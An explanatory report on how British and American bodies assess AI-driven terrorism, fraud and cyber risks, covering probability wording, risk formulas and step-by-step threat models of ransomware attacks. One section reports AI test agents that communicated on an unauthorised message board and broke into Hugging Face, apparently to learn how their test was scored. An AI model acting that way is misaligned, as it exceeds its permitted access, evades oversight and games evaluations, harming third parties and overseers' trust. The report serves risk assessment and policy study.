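# How governments assess the national security risks of AI in terrorism, fraud and cyberattacks

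## What is being assessed, and which bodies assess it

In a national security risk assessment, officials judge how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so that ministers can decide what to do about it. In recent years governments have had to judge how much more dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) has made terrorists, fraudsters and hackers. Officials usually have to work from poor evidence. Much of the best evidence is secret, and what is public is often thin. It also goes out of date quickly, because developers release better models every few months and a careful study may describe systems that attackers have already stopped using.

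On 3 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, launched its annual review, and its chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping software makers find and fix many flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited. Three weeks later the NCSC said that "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the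 transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

These statements do not strictly contradict one another. Exploiting newly found flaws is different from using AI in an attack, and the number of reports can rise because victims have started looking for AI as well as because attackers have started using it. Still, a minister who read only the first statement would have a rather different picture of the threat from one who read only the last.

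### The AI systems in question

Most concern is about frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. People normally use these through the developer's servers, and the developer adds safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests or that detect and block misuse. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter, so whoever runs it can remove its safeguards.

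Open-weight models are not far behind the frontier. The AI Security Institute, the British government's model-testing body, found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. If the gap stays the same, open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed, will be able to do within a year whatever frontier models can do for hackers today.

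An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. It can do some of a criminal's work, whereas a chatbot can only give advice. Martin reported that the attackers behind the autumn rise in Britain were using agents, which they made by connecting software that security professionals use for practice attacks to cheap open models or to illegally resold access to commercial ones.

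### Intelligence assessors

Intelligence assessors have fitted AI into the methods they already used to judge threats. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the NCSC in May 2025, describes how the agency's assessors combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources to produce "key judgements" for policymakers. The public can read these judgements but has to take the classified intelligence behind them on trust.

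The wording of these assessments is deliberately formulaic. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the AI section of the NCSC's annual review, calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, and "unlikely" that it will fundamentally change their goals. Each phrase stands for a range of probability on a fixed table called the probability yardstick.

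These documents go out of date quickly. The 2025 assessment was meant to cover the period to 2027, but by the autumn of 2026 the NCSC had already published a successor covering the period to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. In December it published a further post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which said that progress in frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

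The NCSC deals only with cyber security. For terrorism, the British government relies on the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sits inside the security service MI5. In the United States, the intelligence community, a group of eighteen agencies and offices under the Director of National Intelligence, covers cyber security, terrorism and foreign states. Most of its reports are classified. Its best-known public report is the Annual Threat Assessment, which it prepares for Congress. Allies sometimes publish together. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months rather than years.

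### Model testers

A newer type of body examines the models themselves. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested frontier models since November 2023 and published its first general account of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. Much of its output is never published as a report. Its staff test models before release, which has uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, and advise ministers directly. The day before Burnham appeared in front of the MPs, AISI's two directors sent him a letter, which the institute later posted as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. This concern is more about the systems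 themselves than about criminals who misuse them, and AISI works on both.

The US body that tests AI has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change came from an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). "Super intelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in federal documents it now means AI. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Documents from before the order use the name CAISI.

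The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples listed are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not fraud.

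In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, ExecutiveGov reported, some on unreleased models, and developers had frequently provided versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Although the public never gets these versions, testing them helps show what a model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. If the model refused every request, testers would learn about the safeguards but very little about those capabilities.

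Less of this work now reaches outsiders. The centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, so nobody outside government can check how it reached a result. It also has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the President might bring the centre more money and attention, but both views are guesses for now. One recent product did come out through a company, Scale AI, which in October published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's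 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

CAISSI gets access to models by voluntary agreement, and AISI, which has no legal power to compel access, depends on companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Neither needs permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and both have tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, by downloading it. Governments are therefore guaranteed access to models some months behind the frontier but need permission to test the most advanced ones.

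### AISI's change of remit in 2025

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

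Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and in a written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he maintained that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. Others saw a narrowing. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact objected to the loss of the wider subjects.

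The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which works jointly with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The team brought fraud and cyberattacks explicitly under a single testing body. Terrorism was included less directly. The announcement never uses the word, but chemical and biological weapons are what officials fear most from terrorists with access to AI, and the Home Office, which leads on counter-terrorism, was to work with the team on "a range of crime and security issues". All three subjects can reasonably be said to have come together in February 2025, though terrorism did so only by implication. In July 2025 AISI was still advertising for someone to lead the team's work.

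In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the AI Security Institute explains that it starts by asking what AI can help criminals do today and what it will be able to help them do in future. Staff identify the stages of a crime at which AI could make success more likely or let the criminal target many more victims. They test how far a model's text, audio, images or video would help with those stages, and they search anonymised usage data for signs of misuse. They also ask subject experts to act as criminals and judge how useful the model's answers are. Specialists in national security and serious crime elsewhere in government advise on all of this work, which matters because computer scientists may not know which parts of a fraud are difficult.

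### Police, auditors and legislatures

Interior ministries and police forces see harm after it has happened. The UK Home Office makes policy on policing, terrorism and fraud. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security has published threat assessments, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects complaints from the public and reports the total losses each year. Europol, the European Union's police agency, gathers cases from member states and reports regularly on terrorism and online crime. These bodies hold most of the records of actual crime, but they designed their forms and categories before anyone thought to ask whether the offender had used AI.

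Auditors such as the US Government Accountability Office and Britain's National Audit Office examine whether departments have done their work properly. Legislators can question officials about this, with mixed success. Neither group produces threat estimates. In September 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament complained that AISI had not confirmed a requested meeting for almost two months and had then offered a date in the recess. Members of Congress began asking in August why the American centre's reports had stopped. By then the House science committee had advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, the executive can run the centre largely as it chooses, and in April the centre's newly hired director lost the job within days.

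### Four kinds of evidence

All of these bodies draw on some mixture of four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence: reporting, often secret, on what particular actors want and do | That a given group is interested in AI or is trying to use it | How common this is among groups nobody is watching |
| Capability tests: trials of what a model can do | That a model can complete a task under test conditions | Whether attackers will use it, or succeed with it against a real target |
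| Uplift trials: experiments that compare people given AI with similar people not given it | How much difference the AI made to those people on that task | What a determined criminal would manage with more time, or on another task |
| Recorded incidents: attacks and crimes that victims or police have logged | That a harm has occurred, and roughly how often | Harms still to come, or AI's part in a case where nobody recorded it |

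(Uplift is the improvement AI gives an actor over what the same actor could do without it.)

Assessments of what AI models can do may differ from assessments of what attackers are doing without either being wrong. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from two British ministers to business leaders, warned in April 2026 that new models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. In November the NCSC examined the attacks that organisations were reporting and found no new kinds of weakness in them. Attackers could still use old weaknesses that many organisations had left unfixed.

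It can be hard to tell how much AI contributed to even a single attack. In late November attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British state benefits. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were still going on. But a skilled team with ordinary automation can also move fast. If the investigators find that the attackers used AI, they will still have to work out whether the attack would have failed without it.

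## How officials judge threat, risk and likelihood

Officials who assess risk mostly have to judge attacks that have not happened yet, whereas the investigators at the Department for Work and Pensions are examining something that has. The officials also have to compare possible attacks with one another and with floods and pandemics. They use ordinary English words to describe these judgements, but different parts of government use the same words in different senses.

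### Threat, hazard, vulnerability and risk

A threat is a possible harm from an actor with some intent and capability to cause it. Many assessors add opportunity, meaning that the actor can reach the target. A group that hates a government and has the skill to attack it poses little threat while its members are in prison. Anyone who claims that AI has increased a threat should therefore be able to say which of these three has changed. The NCSC, for instance, doubts that AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals, so it is mainly concerned with capability.

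A hazard is something that can cause harm without anyone intending it, such as a flood or a faulty software update. A vulnerability is a weakness in a building, a computer system or a bank's procedures that an attacker could exploit. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A lone extremist with a chatbot may be a threat but a fairly small risk. Since nobody intends a flood, it is not a threat in this sense, but it may be a very large risk.

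### The formula

Risk analysts often write risk as a product of three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat here is the probability that somebody attempts an attack in a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that criminals attack a payment system this year and a 30% chance that such an attack succeeds, and that a successful attack would cause a loss of £50 million. The risk is 0.1 × 0.3 × £50 million, or £1.5 million a year. Officials can do the same calculation for other systems and spend their money where the risk is largest.

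AI could raise any of the factors. It could lead more people to attempt an attack, make their attempts more likely to succeed, or let one attempt reach more victims. It could also reduce vulnerability, if defenders use it to find and fix flaws first. Capability is hard to assign to a single factor because it affects both whether somebody tries and whether they succeed. An official who hears that AI has made hackers more capable could easily raise both estimates and count the same improvement twice.

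The formula also gives the same result for a certain loss of £1.5 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1.5 billion, although few ministers would treat the two alike.

### Britain's National Risk Register

The British government assesses the likelihood and impact of each risk separately, and plots the risks on a grid in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the companion booklet, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026).

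The department responsible for a risk begins with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after officials have discounted highly unlikely ones. For malicious risks, such as terrorist attacks and cyberattacks, it then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next two years. This period is shorter than the five years used for accidents and natural hazards because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

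The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how officials balance attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets to reach a single percentage chance. It gives no rule for weighing these factors against each other. Officials then convert the percentage into a score of 1 (below 0.2%), 2 (0.2–1%), 3 (1–5%), 4 (5–25%) or 5 (above 25%).

Officials also rate impact from 1 to 5. They score seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services, and combine the results. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), a scenario with 41 to 200 deaths rates 3 for fatalities, and one with more than 1,000 rates 5. Outside experts challenge the scores. Officials also attach a confidence rating, which they draw as lines extending from the dot on the grid. Longer lines mean less confidence.

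On the 2026 grid, cyberattacks have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. Terrorist attacks in public places have a likelihood above 25% and a significant impact, one step worse than in the 2025 edition.

These bands are wide, so a large effect from AI could leave a score unchanged. If AI doubled the chance of the worst-case cyberattack from 8% to 16%, the score would still be 4, whereas a rise from 4% to 6% would increase the score. Comparing scores from one edition to the next therefore doesn't show how much AI has added to a risk.

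AI itself is not on the grid. The government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens security or the economy, rather than an acute risk, an event that needs an emergency response. Fraud is also a chronic risk. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. Officials used scenarios and workshops instead of probabilities, which they thought were less effective for systemic, enduring problems. In one scenario, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks worse while firms cannot hire enough people to defend themselves. A scenario like this may help a company plan, but it does not show whether the danger has grown since last year.

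AI affects the grid only indirectly. At every update, the officials responsible for an acute risk must now show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. The UK government gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can help launch automatically and less skilled people can use AI to carry out. The government does not publish how many percentage points this adds to the likelihood of an attack.

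### Attackers respond to defences

Floods do not look for the lowest wall. Attackers do, and critics of the formula have made much of the difference.

Critics' best-known target was the bioterrorism risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. Analysts drew an event tree, a diagram of the branching points in an attack, and assigned a probability to each branch. Some branches depended on chance and others on the terrorists' decisions. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, objected that such decisions have no fixed probability, because terrorists can see what a country has defended and change their plans. The committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

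The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), which examined methods American officials were using to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. One of his objections was that multiplying the three factors ignores correlations between them, which can be strong enough that sites are ranked in the wrong order.

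Suppose officials do not know whether the defences at site A are working. An attack would succeed 20% of the time if they are and 80% if they have lapsed. Officials think the two equally likely, so they enter 50% for vulnerability. But attackers scout the site first. They never attack if the defences are working and have a 40% chance of attacking if they have lapsed, so the average threat is 20%. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.5, a 10% chance of a successful attack. But because attacks happen only when the defences have lapsed, the true chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 16%. At site B, the chance of an attack is fixed at 25% and its chance of success at 50%, so the chance of a successful attack is 12.5%. If a successful attack would be equally bad at either site, officials who trusted the formula would protect B first, even though a successful attack is more likely at A.

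Cox preferred two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes his conclusion that such models "appear valuable as practical approaches".

Barry Ezell and other risk analysts defended the older methods in 2010. They argued that no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism, and that toy examples did not prove the critics' models would work on a national scale. The critics correctly answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, but that does not show that their alternative works better in practice. To predict an attacker's best response, an analyst has to know what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows about the defences. Officials often have to guess at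 both, and some terrorists do not choose the best response.

In 2010, a second National Research Council committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a good way to break a risk into parts, but it did not accept multiplying them as a way to calculate the risk of terrorism. That position seems sensible. Used as a checklist, the formula helps officials remember that a frightening capability is harmless without someone willing to use it.

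How reliable it is to multiply threat by vulnerability depends on the attack. A fraudster who sends the same message to a million people hardly chooses between them, so threat and vulnerability are close to independent and multiplying them causes little error. The method is much less reliable for a terrorist cell that visits three stations before picking one, because the threat to each station depends partly on how vulnerable it is. AI may make some other crimes similarly targeted. If software agents can examine thousands of companies for weak points with little effort, criminals who once attacked whoever they came across can be more selective.

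### From intelligence to a judgement

Assessors who have to give intent a numerical score rarely have statistics, so they rely on a mixture of secret and open sources. They ask how each source could know what it claims, and whether two reports that seem to agree both came from the same person. They then draft a few key judgements, and colleagues in other agencies look for weaknesses in them.

A finished judgement should state how likely an event is, such as a terrorist group using AI to plan an attack, and how much confidence officials have in that estimate, based on the evidence behind it. If they judge such an attack unlikely with high confidence, a minister can turn to other things. If their confidence is low, the same estimate is a reason to collect more intelligence.

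People easily confuse likelihood with confidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standards for American analysts, forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. British practice varies. The risk register includes confidence lines, but the NCSC's public 2025 assessment of AI gave no confidence levels. It repeatedly used "almost certainly", so readers could see how probable the NCSC thought each development was, but not how good the evidence was.

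Some judgements also depend on conditions. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defences lagged behind or stayed as they were. If defences improve and systems don't become more vulnerable, the judgement was not wrong. It is also very hard to check, because somebody would have to decide whether the condition was met.

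### What "unlikely" means

Intelligence agencies adopted fixed tables of probability because readers kept misunderstanding their words for likelihood. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that sentence, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

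Britain and the United States now each have a table that matches words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The British ranges below come from the UK government's 2025 risk register, and the American ones come from Intelligence Community Directive 203.

| British term | British range | American term | American range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
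| Highly unlikely | 5–25% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The American and British scales differ most on "unlikely". An American analyst can use it for a 42% chance, which a British analyst would have to call a "realistic possibility", a phrase that sounds much more alarming to most readers. The scales differ less on "likely" and "probable", since both countries' ranges begin at 55%. Usage also varies somewhat within Britain. Assessors normally use "highly unlikely" for 10–20%, but the register's range is wider, apparently to match its scoring bands.

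Most of the British ranges have gaps between them, so an assessor who thinks the chance is 37% must choose the range above or below. The gaps stop people from arguing over one-point differences that nobody could justify. The American ranges meet, so analysts can assign any probability between 1% and 99% to a range.

Both tables are least useful for very rare events. "Remote chance" covers everything up to 5%, which includes three of the register's five likelihood scores. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass-casualty attack and a one-in-twenty-five chance are both described as "remote", though the second is forty times as likely. If AI raised the probability of such an attack from the first to the second, an intelligence assessment could keep the same wording. Officials need a numerical probability for the worst kinds of terrorism, because even a small probability can justify a lot of spending.

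### AI in the 2026 American threat assessment

The American Annual Threat Assessment is much less systematic than Britain's register. The Director of National Intelligence released the latest edition on 18 March 2026. Its three parts cover the homeland, "technological challenges" and "diverse threat vectors" (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). AI comes under technological challenges, along with quantum computing.

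The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) passage on AI hardly supports Defense One's headline, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In little more than a page, the Intelligence Community calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and worries mainly about losing the lead in it. It says that China aims to overtake the United States by 2030 and that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars. It adds that AI "has the potential" to help design weapons and influence offensive and defensive cyber operations, and that humans must keep control of the machines.

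The passage gives no probability, either as a number or as a term from the American table. It states without qualification that AI's impact "will increase", or says that AI could do something, which means only that it is possible. The same document is more precise elsewhere, stating that foreign hackers "almost certainly" will continue their activities and that al-Qaeda "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members.

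The agencies also did not connect AI to the crimes that most concern interior ministries. They discussed lone attackers radicalised by online propaganda, drug gangs that commit financial fraud, and ransomware groups that had begun attacking faster and more often, all without mentioning AI. Defense One noticed that they left out disinformation too. The classified version may well go further, but a member of Congress with only the public text could not have learned whether the agencies thought AI had made a terrorist attack or a serious cyberattack more likely. The Five Eyes warning about AI in cyberspace, which the United States joined, came only three months later.

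### Seventeen assessments and one estimate of likelihood

American departments had similar trouble when they were told to assess only AI risk. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as water, power and banking, to assess within 90 days the risks AI might pose to their sectors. These included attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design of AI that cause harm without an attacker.

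Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) then read all 17 of the resulting assessments and checked them for six basic elements. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they report that none of the assessments had all six. The agencies did well on description:

| Element | Assessments that fully included it | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the assessment was done | 15 | 2 | 0 |
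| Uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible risks, with their likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Which measure reduces which risk | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The sixth element was the level of risk, a measure of both how probable a harm is and how large it would be. No agency fully provided one, and only one of the 17 assessments gave any likelihood. By the definition governments use, the assessments were therefore lists of possible harms and remedies, with no basis for deciding which problem to deal with first.

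The agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of data on AI, which was still new in their sectors. Those reasons justify a rough estimate more than they justify leaving one out, since the compilers of Britain's register give a percentage likelihood even for events that have never happened. DHS was also at fault, because its template did not include likelihood.

GAO's definition of likelihood could also cause trouble. It describes likelihood as the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", which covers capability but not intent. However, GAO bases the level of risk on the probability that the event will occur, which does depend on intent. An agency that used the first probability to calculate the level of risk would overstate the danger from attackers who are able but unwilling to attack.

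DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fill the gap and promised new guidance by the end of March 2025, but did not deliver it by then. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and two months later his administration began a review of infrastructure policy, during which DHS paused the related work. GAO recorded in February 2026 that the recommendation was still open, with a new completion date of 31 March 2027, more than three years after the agencies submitted their assessments.

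### A break-in that no human intended

All of these methods assume that officials can sort harms into attacks, where they ask about intent, and accidents, where they do not. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person had told them to attack it.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

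The agents' actions seem to fit only partly with the usual idea of intent. Like hackers, they broke into another organisation's systems to pursue a goal, but they do not appear to have aimed to harm Hugging Face. The usual evidence of intent, such as an ideology, a grievance or a criminal record, would not have helped an intelligence officer predict the break-in. The agents' goal came from the test they had been given, and it might have been different with another test or the next version of the model.

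Officials could call the break-in an accident, since no human meant it to happen. That label is reasonable when judging OpenAI's responsibility. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state has sued the company, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, much as a state might argue after a chemical leak. But the label is misleading when estimating risk because the agents, unlike a chemical leak, searched for a way in. Cox's objection that the places attacked will depend on how well each one is defended therefore applies to them as much as to any terrorist. Under the British rules, an accident would also get the five-year period meant for slow-changing risks, which poorly suits a technology that changes every few months.

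For now, it is probably best to treat such agents as capable actors with uncertain goals, and to spend less effort on whether they "really" intend anything. Hugging Face needed the same defences either way. Assessors need to know how often agents with these abilities escape their limits, what they tend to do next, and how quickly anyone notices.

The British government has moved slowly towards this. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept all the risks under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The guide to the 2026 edition describes no new entries about loss of control.

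In October, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. They would also look at ways to identify and report near misses. Aviation regulators have long relied on such reports because crashes are too rare to learn enough from. If AI developers had to file them too, officials could begin to estimate how often agents exceed their limits without first deciding what the agents intended.

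## Breaking an attack into steps

Officials find it hard to estimate the probability of a serious cyberattack directly because the attacker has to succeed at many steps. They can often estimate the probability of each step and then combine the estimates. To do this, they need a threat model, an explicit account of who might attack what, by which steps, and with what effect.

### Building a threat model

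An analyst begins by choosing an actor, a target and a harm, because a scenario such as "hackers could attack businesses" is too vague to estimate. If the scenario is that about ten experienced criminals lock the files of a firm with 200 employees and demand $100,000, the analyst can try to find out how many such gangs exist, how well firms of that size defend themselves and how often they pay.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, advises modellers to state their assumptions clearly, including the tools, skills and resources an attack needs and how capable the attackers are. Modellers then usually start from the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. That makes sense for national security, but it makes fraud easy to overlook, because fraud often does its damage through a very large number of small losses.

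Next the analyst lists the steps the attacker has to complete and asks whether AI would make each one quicker, cheaper or more likely to succeed. Much depends on who writes the list. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that building threat models by hand is hard to scale up, and that the models inherit the assumptions of the experts who build them. If the expert forgets one way into a network, the analyst won't check whether AI has made it easier to use.

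### A common vocabulary for cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, many analysts take the steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its broadest categories are "tactics", the aims an attacker pursues, and each contains "techniques", the methods for achieving that aim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) counts 14 tactics. Some concern preparation, such as researching the target. Others include getting in ("initial access"), gaining greater rights on a system ("privilege escalation"), spreading to other machines ("lateral movement"), sending out stolen data ("exfiltration") and doing the final damage ("impact").

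Attackers may skip some tactics, repeat others and take them in a different order. Even so, the catalogue lets a company that has been hacked and a laboratory testing a model describe the same step in the same words. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Analysts who study terrorists' use of such weapons therefore have to write their own lists, and two teams may divide the same plot into different steps.

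### Bottlenecks

Suppose a gang wants to extort money from a company. It has to complete four steps, and an analyst has estimated the chance of each:

| Step | Chance of success | Most that AI could multiply the overall chance by, helping with this step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gain an administrator's rights | 0.2 | 5 |
| Copy and lock the files | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Get the company to pay | 0.5 | 2 |

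The chance of completing all four steps is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.04. If AI doubled the chance of gaining an administrator's rights to 0.4, the overall chance would double to 0.08. If AI made copying and locking the files certain, the overall chance would rise by only a quarter, to 0.05, because the gang already had a 0.8 chance of succeeding at that step.

Gaining an administrator's rights is the bottleneck, the step at which the attack is most likely to fail. Modest help from AI at this step could matter a lot to the gang, while AI's ability to write perfect file-locking software might matter little. Small improvements across the steps also multiply. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the four steps by a quarter, the attack's overall chance of success would be about 2.4 times as high.

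AI can also change which step of an attack is the bottleneck. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online summary of studies by SaferAI, the research organisation where Murray works, gives estimates for a ransomware attack on a small firm. It estimates that attackers without AI have more trouble gaining greater access rights than spreading to other machines, but that with the AI of late 2025, spreading is harder. A defender who relied on the old estimates might spend money on the wrong step.

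### Linked steps and repeated attempts

Cox's objection to multiplying correlated factors applies to steps too. Each figure has to be the chance of completing a step for attackers who have completed the earlier ones, not an average over all attackers. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled, with chances of 0.8, 0.35, 0.9 and 0.8 at the four steps, and half are unskilled, with chances of 0.2, 0.05, 0.7 and 0.2. The averages are the same as in the table. But the skilled gangs succeed about 20% of the time and the unskilled ones almost never, so the overall rate is about 10%, two and a half times the result of multiplying the averages. The averages give too low a rate because most gangs that get into a network are skilled, and skilled gangs are also better at the later steps.

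AI can link steps in the same way. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that is useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for hiding it from defenders, so an analyst who treats the two abilities as unrelated will make errors. Estimating every such link is laborious, because a risk model with ten factors has 45 pairs. Links can also work against the attacker. For example, a gang may set off an alarm while gaining greater access rights, prompting the company to protect its files.

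The gang's 4% chance of success assumes one attack, with one try at each step. If it attacks ten similar companies, with an independent 4% chance at each, it has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. It may also be able to repeat a single step. Five independent tries at gaining an administrator's rights would raise its chance of completing that step from 20% to 67%, and its overall chance against one company from 4% to 13%. Getting in and getting paid, at 50% each, would then be the harder steps. If AI doubled the chance of success on each of those five tries, the overall chance would rise from 13% to about 18%, an increase of a little over a third. With only one try at that step, the same improvement would double the overall chance, from 4% to 8%.

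AI agents could let attackers retry with little effort, which may matter as much as any new skill. But retrying doesn't help if the target has fixed the only weakness the attackers know about, and each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

Attackers may also have several ways in. If one works 30% of the time and another 20%, independently of each other, and the gang can try both, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Closing the better route would still leave it with a 20% chance.

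### From one attack to a year's losses

The success rate is only part of what AI could change. SaferAI combined it with the number of attacks and the damage they do in two papers published in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and the cybersecurity paper applied it. Its central calculation is:

expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

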